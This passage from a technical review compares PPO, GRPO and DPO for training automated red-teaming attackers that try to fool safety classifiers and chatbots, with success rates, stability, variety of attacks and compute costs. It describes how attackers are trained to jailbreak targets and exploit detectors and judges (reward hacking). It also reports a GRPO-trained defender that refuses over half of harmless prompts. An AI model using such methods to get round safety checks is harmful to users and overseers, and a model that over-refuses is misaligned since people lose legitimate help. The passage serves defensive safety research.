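| A | 0.03 | −0.78 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.13 | −0.68 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.58 | −0.23 | −0.4 |
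| D | 0.78 | −0.03 | +0.6 |
| E | 2.53 | +1.72 | +0.6 |

With the negative log-likelihood reward, GRPO slightly discourages D, even though D fools the classifier, because E raises the average above D's reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO encourages D and E equally, as DuoGuard's pairs do. But with this reward, every advantage is 0 if the classifier gets all five candidates right or all five wrong. Such a seed also gives DPO no right-or-wrong pair.

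Many implementations also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that would change E's advantage from 1.72 to 1.90. The division matters more when the classifier is confident and correct about the whole group. The rewards may then differ by only a few thousandths, but dividing makes the advantages as large as those from a seed with real errors. This helps a generator that has not yet fooled the classifier if the small differences are meaningful, but otherwise it amplifies noise.

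The division may explain part of GRPO's success. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) reports that GRPO improved on PPO's F1 score by about 0.01 in a small task of choosing among explanations. PPO gained the same amount when it used GRPO's rescaled advantages, so the benefit came from the rescaling, not the absence of a value network.

GRPO normally needs fresh samples. PPO can make several updates on one batch because it corrects for the growing difference between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof for this correction needs a separate advantage for each token, which GRPO does not have, so they made only one update per batch. DPO's loss makes no assumption about where the pairs came from, so it can be used offline, round by round or online.

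### Red-teaming generators in 2026

Several of the red-teaming models published in 2026 use GRPO with fresh samples, including the attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. DPO is still in use as well. CHILLGuard used it against a safety classifier, and Zhu and Yang used it to train attacks on AI agents.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an online system in detail. The NVIDIA researchers wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in words, including goals absent from its training. They started from Qwen3-8B, which has ordinary safety training, whereas DuoGuard needed an uncensored model.

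A much larger model wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request, and criteria for judging success. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts. For each prompt, the attacker wrote five attacks, a target chatbot replied to them, and a judge model applied the criteria to the replies. A successful attack earned a reward of 1, an unsuccessful one 0, and a badly formatted one −0.2. GRPO then compared the five rewards.

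On the training goals, the average attack success rate rose from 33.89% for the untrained model to 85% for the version that did best in validation. On new goals, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%, and another version, trained against a different chatbot, reached 37.8%. The training and new-goal figures are not directly comparable, because a judge model assessed the training goals and fixed detection programs assessed the new ones. For some of the new goals, every attacker scored 0 because the generated prompts had changed the goal into something the detector did not look for. This drift arose before the attacker wrote anything.

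The attacker can also learn less from each group as its success rate rises. If the five attempts were independent, 87% of prompts would produce both successes and failures at a success rate of 34%, but only 56% would at 85%. Results on some of the new goals peaked before training ended, which Padmakumar and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker was overfitting to the training goals.

Each result comes from a single run, and none of the runs used DPO, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement required online training. The reward also came from a judge of the chatbot's replies, not from a classifier that was itself the target. In some early experiments, which were closer to DuoGuard's situation, the attacker had one goal and its reward came directly from a detection program. It tended to write simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. Padmakumar and colleagues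 suggest that the varied prompts and judging criteria prevented this in the main system. A generator trained online against a single classifier would lack varied goals and criteria, so it would depend more on checks such as DuoGuard's harm rating.

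## Training stability and loss of variety

Deng and colleagues gave training stability as one of their two reasons for choosing DPO over PPO. When training is unstable, reward can drop suddenly, the generator can produce unreadable text, or runs with the same settings can produce very different generators. Even when training goes smoothly, the generator can settle on one kind of attack, which leaves the classifier with little to learn.

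### Why PPO could be unstable with a changing classifier

PPO uses a value network to predict rewards, and its predictions become outdated when the classifier changes. Suppose candidates receive an average reward of 1.0 and the value network has learned to predict this. Developers then retrain the classifier on its mistakes, and the average reward drops to 0.2. Until the value network adjusts, a typical candidate has an advantage of −0.8, and even an unusually successful one with a reward of 0.9 has an advantage of −0.1. PPO makes all these candidates less likely and shifts the lost probability to texts the classifier has not scored.

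Many implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages, which corrects a uniform drop in reward. But retraining the classifier mostly removes the mistakes that the generator has been exploiting, so the value network still overestimates the reward for rewrites that relied on them, and PPO may abandon those rewrites too quickly. DuoGuard's classifier changes only between rounds, so developers could train the value network alone on the first batches of each round before they update the generator. If the classifier changed at every update, it would be harder to keep the value network from lagging behind.

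The negative log-likelihood reward can also be extremely large for a few candidates. For example, a batch of 64 might contain 63 candidates with a reward of 0.1 and one ordinary classifier mistake with a reward of 2.3. PPO implementations usually subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by the standard deviation. If we ignore the value network, this gives the mistake an advantage of 7.9. If the classifier assigns a probability of one in a million to the correct label of one of the other 63 candidates, that candidate's reward is 13.8 and its advantage is 7.8. The ordinary mistake's advantage then falls to 1.1.

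Clipping limits how far the batch can change each token's probability, but the extreme candidate still largely determines the direction of the update. It also disrupts the value network, because that network trains on squared errors. If the network had predicted 0.1 for both candidates, the extreme candidate's error would count about 39 times as much as the ordinary one's. Capping the reward at 3.0 would help a lot, because the two advantages would then be 6.3 and 4.7.

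PPO also has many settings. Besides the learning rate, batch size and β, developers have to choose the clipping range, the number of passes over each batch, the value network's learning rate and a way of estimating advantages. The programming experiments of Xu and colleagues showed that results depend heavily on such settings. With DPO, developers mainly have to choose β, a learning rate, a number of passes and a rule for building pairs.

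Results from online reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs. Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers with each of their reward designs. When the reward was only a moderation classifier's score and a length penalty, the attackers succeeded in 96% of attempts on average, and the runs varied by about 5 percentage points. With added rewards for novelty, the average was 69% and the variation 42 points. The simple classifier reward was fairly dependable, but the classifier judged a chatbot's replies and stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well PPO would work with a target that changes every round.

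### How DPO can go wrong

DPO's loss depends on the margin between two texts, so it can fall while both texts become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred text from −50 to −55 and that of the dispreferred text from −50 to −70. The margin grows from 0 to 15 and the loss falls, but the generator is now about 150 times less likely to write the text that fooled the classifier.

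DPO can make preferred texts less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it and reports that the probabilities of preferred and dispreferred texts both tend to approach zero. According to the summary of earlier work in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO tends to lower the probability of dispreferred texts more than it raises that of preferred ones, and the result depends heavily on how the model was fine-tuned beforehand. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred texts become less likely in test data as well as in the training pairs.

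In a red-teaming generator, the lost probability could move to other successful attacks, but it could also move to refusals, rewrites that have drifted, or texts that the classifier catches easily. DPO cannot directly detect where it goes, because it never scores texts outside the pairs.

According to the theory in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a text's probability if the text wins more of its comparisons than the current model predicts. DuoGuard's preferred candidates win every comparison, so their probabilities would keep rising if each text's probability could change separately. But all texts in a language model share the same parameters, so an update that suppresses the phrases of one candidate also suppresses them in another.

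Similar pairs are therefore the riskiest, and *DPO-Shift* identifies similarity as an important cause of displacement. DuoGuard's pairs are likely to be similar because both candidates come from the same seed and follow the same instruction about subject, tone and length.

A fall in the preferred text's probability need not be a defect. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that preferred texts are often among those the reference model is already most likely to write. If the preferences reward many different qualities, the best policy spreads its probability more widely, so these texts become less likely. A red-teaming developer might welcome that if the probability spreads to other working attacks. But the argument concerns general instruction-following, and right-or-wrong verdicts from one classifier are a much narrower preference, so it may not carry over.

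DPO's other weakness is that when one candidate always wins, it keeps trying to widen the margin between the two without limit. A small β makes the updates weaken more slowly as the margin grows. Each pair's weight in the update starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.27 when β times the margin reaches 1, which takes a margin of 10 with β at 0.1 and 100 with β at 0.01. In DuoGuard, where β is 0.01, a pair with a margin of 15 would still have a weight of 0.46. The weighting is meant to keep the model from degenerating, but it has little effect when β is that small.

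### DuoGuard's generator settings

Besides a β of 0.01, a low learning rate and a single pass over the pairs, Deng and colleagues list a setting called "RPO alpha" with a value of 0.4 but do not explain it. In widely used DPO software, a setting of this name adds the average negative log-likelihood of the preferred text to the loss. Write w for the preferred candidate, T for its number of tokens and h for the margin. The loss for a pair is then

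L = −log σ(βh) − 0.4 · log p(w) / T.

The second term rewards the generator for making the preferred candidate more likely in absolute terms, so it works against displacement. If the candidate in the earlier example had 40 tokens, the fall in its log-probability from −50 to −55 would add 0.05 to the loss, while the wider margin would subtract 0.07. Displacement would still lower the loss, but by about 0.02 instead of 0.07.

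With β this small, the added term is a large part of the training. At the start, the DPO term raises the preferred candidate's log-probability with a strength of β/2, or 0.005. For a 40-token text, the added term raises it with a strength of 0.4/40, or 0.01, twice that of the DPO term. The two are equal at 80 tokens. At a β of 0.1, the DPO term would be five times as strong as the added term for the 40-token text. If the software works as described, DuoGuard's generator learns short rewrites more by imitating its own successes than by comparing them with its failures. Any stability in its training may come as much from ordinary supervised learning as from DPO.

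The convergence proof also does not cover these settings. It requires β to be large enough to keep an expression containing the factor γ^(−1−1/β) below 1, where γ is the lowest probability the classifier is allowed to give a label. With γ at 0.1 and β at 0.01, this factor is 10¹⁰¹.

Deng and colleagues report no training curves for the generator and no repeated runs, so their results cannot confirm that DPO was stable. They also describe retraining the classifier from scratch in every round as a stability measure.

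### AdvGame: DPO, IPO and GRPO in one system

The most direct comparison of DPO with online reinforcement learning in adversarial safety training comes from Meta. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained an attacker and a chatbot, the defender, at the same time. They call the system AdvGame and presented it at the ICML conference. One training step works like this:

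1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed and writes two rewrites.
2. A judge model checks whether each rewrite keeps the seed's meaning.
3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful rewrite, and the judge picks the better reply.
4. The judge compares the better replies to the two rewrites and decides which rewrite served the attacker best.
5. The attacker and the defender each take one DPO step on the resulting pairs.

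The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues did not give the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then have won by making the defender produce gibberish. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it, and if both change it, the attacker learns nothing from that seed. This rule is stricter than a fixed penalty for label drift, because no amount of success against the defender can make up for a change of meaning.

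In the main experiments, the attacker and the defender both started from Qwen2.5-7B, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge. β was 0.1 and the learning rate was 10⁻⁶. The rewrites and replies were generated with a moving average of each model's recent weights instead of its latest weights, which made training slightly off-policy.

The judge normally saw both replies together and chose between them (pairwise judging). In point-wise judging, it scored each reply separately, and the higher score won. The next table gives the defender's results after training. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates on sets of ready-made attacks (lower is better). Arena-Hard measures how useful the chatbot's answers are (higher is better).

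| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| DPO, pairwise judge, averaged weights | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| IPO, pairwise judge, averaged weights | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
| DPO with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| DPO with a point-wise judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| DPO without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
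| GRPO, point-wise judge, latest weights | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| GRPO with averaged weights | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% | 56.4 |

Paulus and colleagues report that DPO and IPO trained smoothly, whereas GRPO's rewards fluctuated and the defender's reward declined over time. DPO and IPO gave almost the same results, so DPO's lack of a stopping point, which IPO corrects, seems to have done little harm here. This may not hold for DuoGuard, because AdvGame generates new pairs at every step, while DuoGuard's generator may train on the same stored set for thousands of updates.

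### How much of the gap comes from DPO

DPO's defender was much safer than GRPO's, but the two runs also differed in how the judge scored replies and in which weights generated the texts. Most of DPO's lead disappeared when it used a point-wise judge. Averaged over the three sets of attacks, the attack success rate was 7.8% for standard DPO, 21.9% for DPO with a point-wise judge and 23.0% for GRPO. GRPO and point-wise DPO were less than a point apart on HarmBench, but GRPO was about 9 points better on WildJailbreak and 11 points worse on DAN.

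Paulus and colleagues also tried the reverse change, giving GRPO a pairwise judge. This made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so they kept the point-wise judge for their main comparison. The form of judging affects both algorithms.

The choice of weights used to generate the texts mattered even more. When the texts were sampled from the latest weights, DPO did worse than GRPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, despite its pairwise judge. Sampling from averaged weights helped DPO but badly hurt GRPO. DPO's advantage in these experiments may therefore come mainly from its tolerance of slightly old samples, which lets developers smooth the training in a way that GRPO does not allow. Paulus and colleagues do not report a DPO run with both a point-wise judge and the latest weights, which would be the closest match to GRPO.

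Paulus and colleagues suspect that point-wise judges are easier to exploit than pairwise ones. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter judge gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter judge, which they read as a sign of increased reward hacking. DuoGuard lacks the benefit of pairwise judging, because a classifier's likelihood is also a point-wise score. The comparison is imperfect, since a judge's score is an unreliable estimate of something else, while the generator is supposed to change the target classifier's score itself. DuoGuard's harm rating is a closer parallel, because an 8-billion-parameter model rates each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

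Their second set of experiments, with Llama-3.1-8B as the defender, does not repeat the ranking:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |
| GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 45.6% | 20.7 |

The defender trained with GRPO resisted almost every attack, but it failed to answer more than half of the harmless prompts written to look like attacks. DPO struck a better balance, although it barely improved on DAN. With GRPO, Llama was too cautious and Qwen was not safe enough, so the results do not point to a single flaw in the algorithm. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or reward design might improve GRPO, and they do not report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

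All these figures describe the defender, whereas DuoGuard uses DPO to train the attacker. The defender's results are only loosely connected to the attacker's training. With an attacker trained only to produce the right format, the defender's HarmBench figure rose by just 0.4 points, although the effect was larger on the other two sets. Paulus and colleagues also tested the DPO attacker separately, with ten attempts at each request. It succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model and 34.4% against the original Llama model. Three established attack methods, which search afresh for each request, scored between 45% and 62% on Qwen and between 42% and 49% on Llama. They report no matching test of the attacker trained with GRPO, so AdvGame does not show which algorithm trains the better attacker.

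Neither algorithm in AdvGame uses a value network, so the fluctuations under GRPO are not evidence of the lag expected with PPO. The same limit applies to Liu and colleagues' attacker. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes its algorithm as a variant of PPO without a value network.

### AdvGRPO: stable training with GRPO

In June 2026, Microsoft researchers showed in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that GRPO can train an attacker and a defender together without becoming unstable. Their system, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. It then trains the attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B defender against each other in turns, with ten updates each.

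GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge and gives several point-wise scores, including one for how far a reply meets the harmful objective and another for the attacker's prompt. In a plain sum, a score that varies little within a group barely affects the result. AdvGRPO therefore rescales each score within its group before adding them, so that small but consistent differences still count.

The researchers removed these features one at a time and ran every version with three random seeds. The table gives the defender's average attack success rate and the standard deviation:

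| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Scores added without separate rescaling | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| Turns of one update instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |

The researchers call every version stable because the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests throughout. The safety results still varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 15 points on WildJailbreak for two versions. If AdvGame's runs varied as much, chance alone could explain its 9-point difference between GRPO and point-wise DPO on WildJailbreak.

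Removing any one of these features did not make training unstable, so no single feature fully explains why GRPO worked here and struggled in AdvGame. The judge may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4.1 is stronger than AdvGame's judges and used a detailed scoring scheme. AdvGRPO also trained small add-on sets of weights instead of the full models, which may limit sudden changes.

It is hard to tell which system produced the safer defender, because both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but the two papers report different scores for that model before further training. The figures below are for the versions whose attacker also had 7 billion parameters. The XSTest row shows the share of harmless requests answered, and the other rows show attack success rates.

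| Benchmark | AdvGame, before | AdvGame, after DPO | AdvGRPO, before | AdvGRPO, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.4% | 81.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 39.3% | 25.7% |

AdvGRPO's defender scores 14 points higher than AdvGame's on XSTest after training, but it was already 13 points ahead before training. AdvGRPO counts the final lead as an advantage over AdvGame, though the two papers used different models to judge the answers, which probably accounts for much of the difference. On the three sets of attacks, success rates fell more for AdvGame, in both absolute and relative terms. This is stronger evidence for AdvGame's whole recipe, which includes pairwise judging and averaged weights, than for DPO's loss.

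Unlike AdvGame, the Microsoft study measured in detail how much GRPO improved its attackers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker limited to one message succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 33.0% of HarmBench requests before training and 79.5% afterwards. But its attacks grew more alike during training, and by the end nearly all relied on a few framings.

### Why attacks become alike

A reward for success alone does not favour variety, so a generator that has found one reliable attack gains nothing by finding another. Only the penalty for diverging from the reference model limits the loss of variety, and this penalty weakens as β falls.

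Training can also reduce the variety of attacks when several work equally well. Suppose a generator writes one kind of successful attack 40% of the time, another 4% of the time, and fails the other 56%. Both kinds earn a reward of 1. In the simplest form of policy gradient, with one adjustable score for each kind of text and no penalty, each successful kind's score rises at a rate proportional to how often the generator already writes it. The common attack's score therefore initially rises ten times as fast. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the common attack is about 100 times as frequent as the other, up from 10 times at the start.

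Small groups add to the loss of variety. If a tenth of the generator's successful attacks are of a rarer kind, 43% of groups of eight successful attacks contain none of that kind.

When Beutel and colleagues rewarded an attacker only on a moderation classifier's verdict, its attacks became almost identical, and none achieved the specific goal it had been given. DuoGuard could face a similar problem. Its harm rating checks whether a candidate keeps its seed's harmful or harmless label, but not whether it keeps the seed's subject, so a generator could produce preferred candidates by turning many different seeds into the same kind of text.

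A model trained on a narrow set of attacks can also remain vulnerable to other kinds. The Microsoft researchers suggest that this may explain why their defender was weak against DAN, a set of attacks in a style that their attacker did not use.

### Rewards and training methods that preserve variety

Curiosity bonuses reward the attacker for writing attacks unlike its earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues compared this approach with several of their own. They measured variety by the average distance between the attacks' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). They also measured variety after removing the part of each embedding that reflects the attack's goal, which leaves mainly its style.

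| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example in its instructions | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for the classifier's verdict | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With a curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With specific goals and a reward for staying close to an example | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attempts and a reward for differences between them | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
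| The same, but rewarding only differences in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity bonus quadrupled the first measure of variety, but the attacks still looked fairly similar to a human reader. Giving each attack its own goal and example worked better and reduced the success rate less. The examples differed widely, so an attacker that stayed close to them could not write the same thing every time. DuoGuard's two million seeds could serve as the examples if the reward also measured how close a candidate stays to its seed. At present, only the instructions include this requirement.

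In the multi-step versions, the attacker's input included its earlier attempts at a goal, and it received a higher reward for a new approach. DuoGuard samples its eight candidates independently, so no candidate can be conditioned on the others to avoid repetition.

With generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, the generator learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to seek the highest reward. If one attack has twice the reward of another, the generator should write it twice as often. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* applied this to prompts that draw harmful replies, and added a second stage that fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the successful attacks collected in the first.

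The best generator for the objective behind PPO and DPO also spreads its probability across attacks, in proportion to exp(r/β) times the reference probability. A GFlowNet trained on an exponentiated reward has a similar target, which also becomes narrow if the reward is scaled too steeply. The GFlowNet mainly adds a way to train towards the whole distribution, and this training can use stored attacks as well as new ones. The second stage resembles the likelihood term in DuoGuard's loss, since both train a model to imitate attacks that worked.

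The Microsoft researchers tried to preserve variety by controlling entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. One method added a bonus for high entropy in the first five tokens, where the attacker tends to commit itself to an approach. The other rescaled the update for each token so that entropy stayed roughly constant overall. They trained three attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks per objective:

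| Method | Success rate | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rescaled updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus varied the wording more than the meaning, and it lowered success by about 10 points. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent. Rescaling the updates changed little. The researchers read the attacks and found that neither method had produced substantially different strategies. *Learning to Attack and Defend* concludes that a remedy probably has to reward variety of strategy directly. Beutel and colleagues' results for style support that conclusion.

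### Whether DPO keeps more variety than PPO

The experiments above do not settle this question. Neither Beutel and colleagues nor the Microsoft researchers trained an attacker with DPO. Paulus and colleagues used both DPO and GRPO but report no measure of how varied the attacks were.

DuoGuard's scheme may produce more variety because its preference pairs never contain two successful candidates, so a narrow success counts as much as an extreme one. But this benefit comes from using right-or-wrong verdicts, so developers could also get it with PPO or GRPO by using a right-or-wrong reward.

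DPO also shares the bias towards attacks that are already common, because the generator writes its own candidates and common kinds of attack win more pairs. In principle DPO partly corrects this, because a pair loses weight once the generator clearly ranks the winner above the loser, and pairs with rarer attacks then count for more. At DuoGuard's β of 0.01 the weights barely change during training, so the correction would be slight. The added likelihood term also favours the most frequent kind of success among the samples, so it does not help.

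Deng and colleagues report the mix of languages in their new data but not how much the candidates for each seed differ. They have eight candidates per seed from the generator both before and after DPO training, so they could test directly whether training made the candidates more alike by measuring the distance in meaning within each set of eight.

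## Memory, computing time and queries

Deng and colleagues gave computational efficiency as their other reason for choosing DPO over PPO. DPO needs much less memory than PPO, almost entirely because it has no value network, but GRPO doesn't have one either. The time saving is smaller because DuoGuard's generator still produces new candidates in every round.

### What each method keeps in memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count the parameters, their gradients, two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter, and the activations (intermediate results needed to compute the gradients). In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, leaving aside activations:

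- 2 bytes for the parameter in 16-bit precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages.

Training DuoGuard's 8-billion-parameter generator therefore takes about 128 GB. A frozen model needs 2 bytes per parameter, which is 16 GB for the reference model and 1 GB for the classifier. The table's figures apply when developers train all of the generator's parameters and PPO's value network is as large as the generator.

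| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Value network | 128 GB | – | – |
| Reference model | 16 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB or none |
| Classifier | 1 GB | 1 GB | – |
| Total | 273 GB | 145 GB | 144 GB or 128 GB |

PPO would need at least four 80 GB GPUs, while GRPO and DPO would need at least two each. These figures exclude activations, whose memory use depends on batch size and text length. PPO and GRPO also need memory to generate candidates during training, whereas DPO can generate them before training.

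DPO doesn't need to keep the reference model loaded during training, because its pairs don't change. Developers can run the reference model over the pairs once, store two log-probabilities for each pair and unload the model. For 160,000 pairs, the stored numbers take about 1.3 MB. PPO and GRPO train on new texts in every batch, so they need the reference model throughout training.

Other assumptions would change the totals. A value network with 0.5 billion parameters would add only 8 GB to PPO, though it might predict rewards less accurately. If developers stored everything in 16-bit precision, the generator would take 64 GB, and PPO would need 145 GB and DPO 80 GB.

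DPO saves only 1 GB of memory when the reward model is DuoGuard's small classifier. It saves more in ordinary preference training, where the reward model is a large language model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model would take up another 16 GB during PPO or GRPO, and 128 GB during its own training.

### Low-rank adapters

Developers can shrink these differences with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* used adapters of rank 64 on every linear layer. On DuoGuard's generator, such adapters would have about 168 million parameters, or 2% of the model, and training them would take 2.7 GB of memory beyond the 16 GB for the frozen weights.

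Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so the reference model needs no extra memory. PPO's value network can be a second set of adapters on the same frozen weights. Total memory then falls to about 22 GB for PPO, 20 GB for GRPO and 19 GB for DPO, and DPO's advantage over PPO drops from 129 GB to about 4 GB. DuoGuard trains all of the generator's parameters, so it gets the larger saving from DPO.

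### Where DuoGuard's time goes

Deng and colleagues report that in each round, generating data takes about 48 hours, training the generator takes 16 hours and training the classifier takes 10 hours, on GPUs similar to NVIDIA's H100. They don't state the number of GPUs, so readers can't convert these times into GPU-hours or compare them directly with other projects.

Generation takes 48 of the 74 hours (65%). Those 48 hours may also include the harm ratings, for which the generator's base model writes a number and then one or two sentences of reasons. Developers could stop the model after the number without changing the rating.

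Online reinforcement learning spends a similar share of its time on generation. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four algorithms, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports between 58% and 71% for a model with 7 billion parameters. The share rises with text length. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84% to 91% when models could write up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when they could write 32,000 or more. Red-teaming candidates are usually much shorter than these limits.

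DPO still requires this computation when it runs in repeated rounds, and *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO as computationally demanding for that reason. Even if training the generator took no time, a DuoGuard round would still last 58 hours, only 22% less than now.

### Sampling as a separate job

DPO lets developers run sampling as one large batch job, separate from training. In a simple online system, each update has to wait for the slowest text in the batch. In an example from *EfficientRollout* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 99% of the texts were finished within about 30 seconds, but the last took about 123. The system also has to pass the new weights to the software that generates the texts. In the first reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), this kind of preparation took 15% of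 the time for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 37% for generation.

DuoGuard can avoid most of this waiting because it generates all of a round's candidates with the same weights. As soon as one candidate finishes, the GPU can start another. Developers can also divide the job among machines, each with its own copy of the generator, and filter the candidates before training starts.

Developers can save more time by reusing the same candidates across several DPO runs, for example to compare five values of β. Generating the candidates once and training five generators on them takes 48 + 5 × 16 = 128 hours at DuoGuard's speeds. Five online runs would take 320 hours if each also needed 48 hours of sampling and 16 hours of training. The saving applies to one round, because the five generators would each write different candidates in the next, and the old samples become less useful as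 the generator changes.

Deng and colleagues also reused their synthetic data to train two larger classifiers, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. These averaged F1 scores of 75.7% and 76.2% in English, compared with 74.9% for the original classifier. Developers who use PPO could also save their candidates to train larger classifiers, so this benefit isn't specific to DPO.

Online methods can speed up generation by reusing old samples. *SRT* guesses a model's next tokens from its earlier responses to the same prompt, which are often similar. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) used a different source of guesses and made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, with almost identical accuracy during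 training. At 1.5 times the speed, DuoGuard's sampling would take 32 hours instead of 48, and the 16 hours saved would equal the generator's entire DPO training time. The gain might be smaller in a large batch job that already keeps the GPUs busy.

### Measured costs of PPO, DPO and GRPO

AdvGame uses DPO with new samples at every update. Paulus and colleagues used 16 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, eight for sampling and eight for training, and stopped each run after 48 hours or 1,000 updates, so a run could use up to 768 GPU-hours. With 32 seeds per update, 1,000 updates involve 64,000 rewrites by the attacker, up to 128,000 replies by the defender and up to 160,000 decisions by the judge. The GRPO runs had the same limits, so these limits don't show which algorithm needs less computing time.

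*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives a closer comparison of methods that all generate new texts. On two GPUs, PPO took 14.10 minutes per batch and GRPO took 12.85, so omitting the value network saved about 9%. Repeated supervised fine-tuning, which has a simpler update, took 11.79 minutes, 16% less than PPO. DPO would probably save a similar amount of time if its samples were regenerated as often.

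DPO can save much more when the preference pairs already exist. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers took 1,697 GPU-hours, not counting failed attempts, while continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together took 327. The reinforcement learning involved long reasoning texts, so the gap would be smaller for short red-teaming candidates.

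DPO still takes more computing time per example than ordinary supervised training. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 32.6 hours for three passes of DPO on one H100, compared with 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning. This is partly because each DPO example contains two texts, and the reference model has to process both unless developers have stored its log-probabilities.

Differences in hardware make some comparisons hard to interpret. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists 150 minutes for DPO on one A40 GPU and 106 minutes for PPO on one A100. An A100 is about twice as fast on paper, so DPO probably needed less computing, although it took longer. Studies can also understate the computing DPO needs by leaving out what was used to produce its data. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) avoids this by counting the time for generating,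 scoring and training. It gave DPO and GRPO nearly equal budgets of 2.99 and 2.92 hours on eight A100s, so that differences in quality would not reflect differences in computing time.

### When each score costs money

DuoGuard's classifier takes about 16 milliseconds to check a text, and developers can run it as often as they like. A commercial moderation service may charge for each query or limit how many a customer can make. Scoring eight candidates for each of DuoGuard's 2.06 million seeds would require 16.5 million queries. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, one round would cost $16,500. At a limit of 1,000 queries per minute, the round would take more than 11 days.

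Filtering the candidates first reduces the number of queries. In the earlier example, only five of the eight candidates passed DuoGuard's checks. Developers would need to query the two with the wrong rating only if they wanted one to replace a missing dispreferred candidate. PPO and GRPO can save queries in the same way by giving rejected candidates a fixed low reward.

A service's scores stay valid until the provider changes the service, so developers using DPO can try another β, loss or rule for building pairs without making more queries. With PPO or GRPO, each run generates new candidates, which need their own scores. But old scores can't fully replace new ones, as the protein experiment described earlier suggests.

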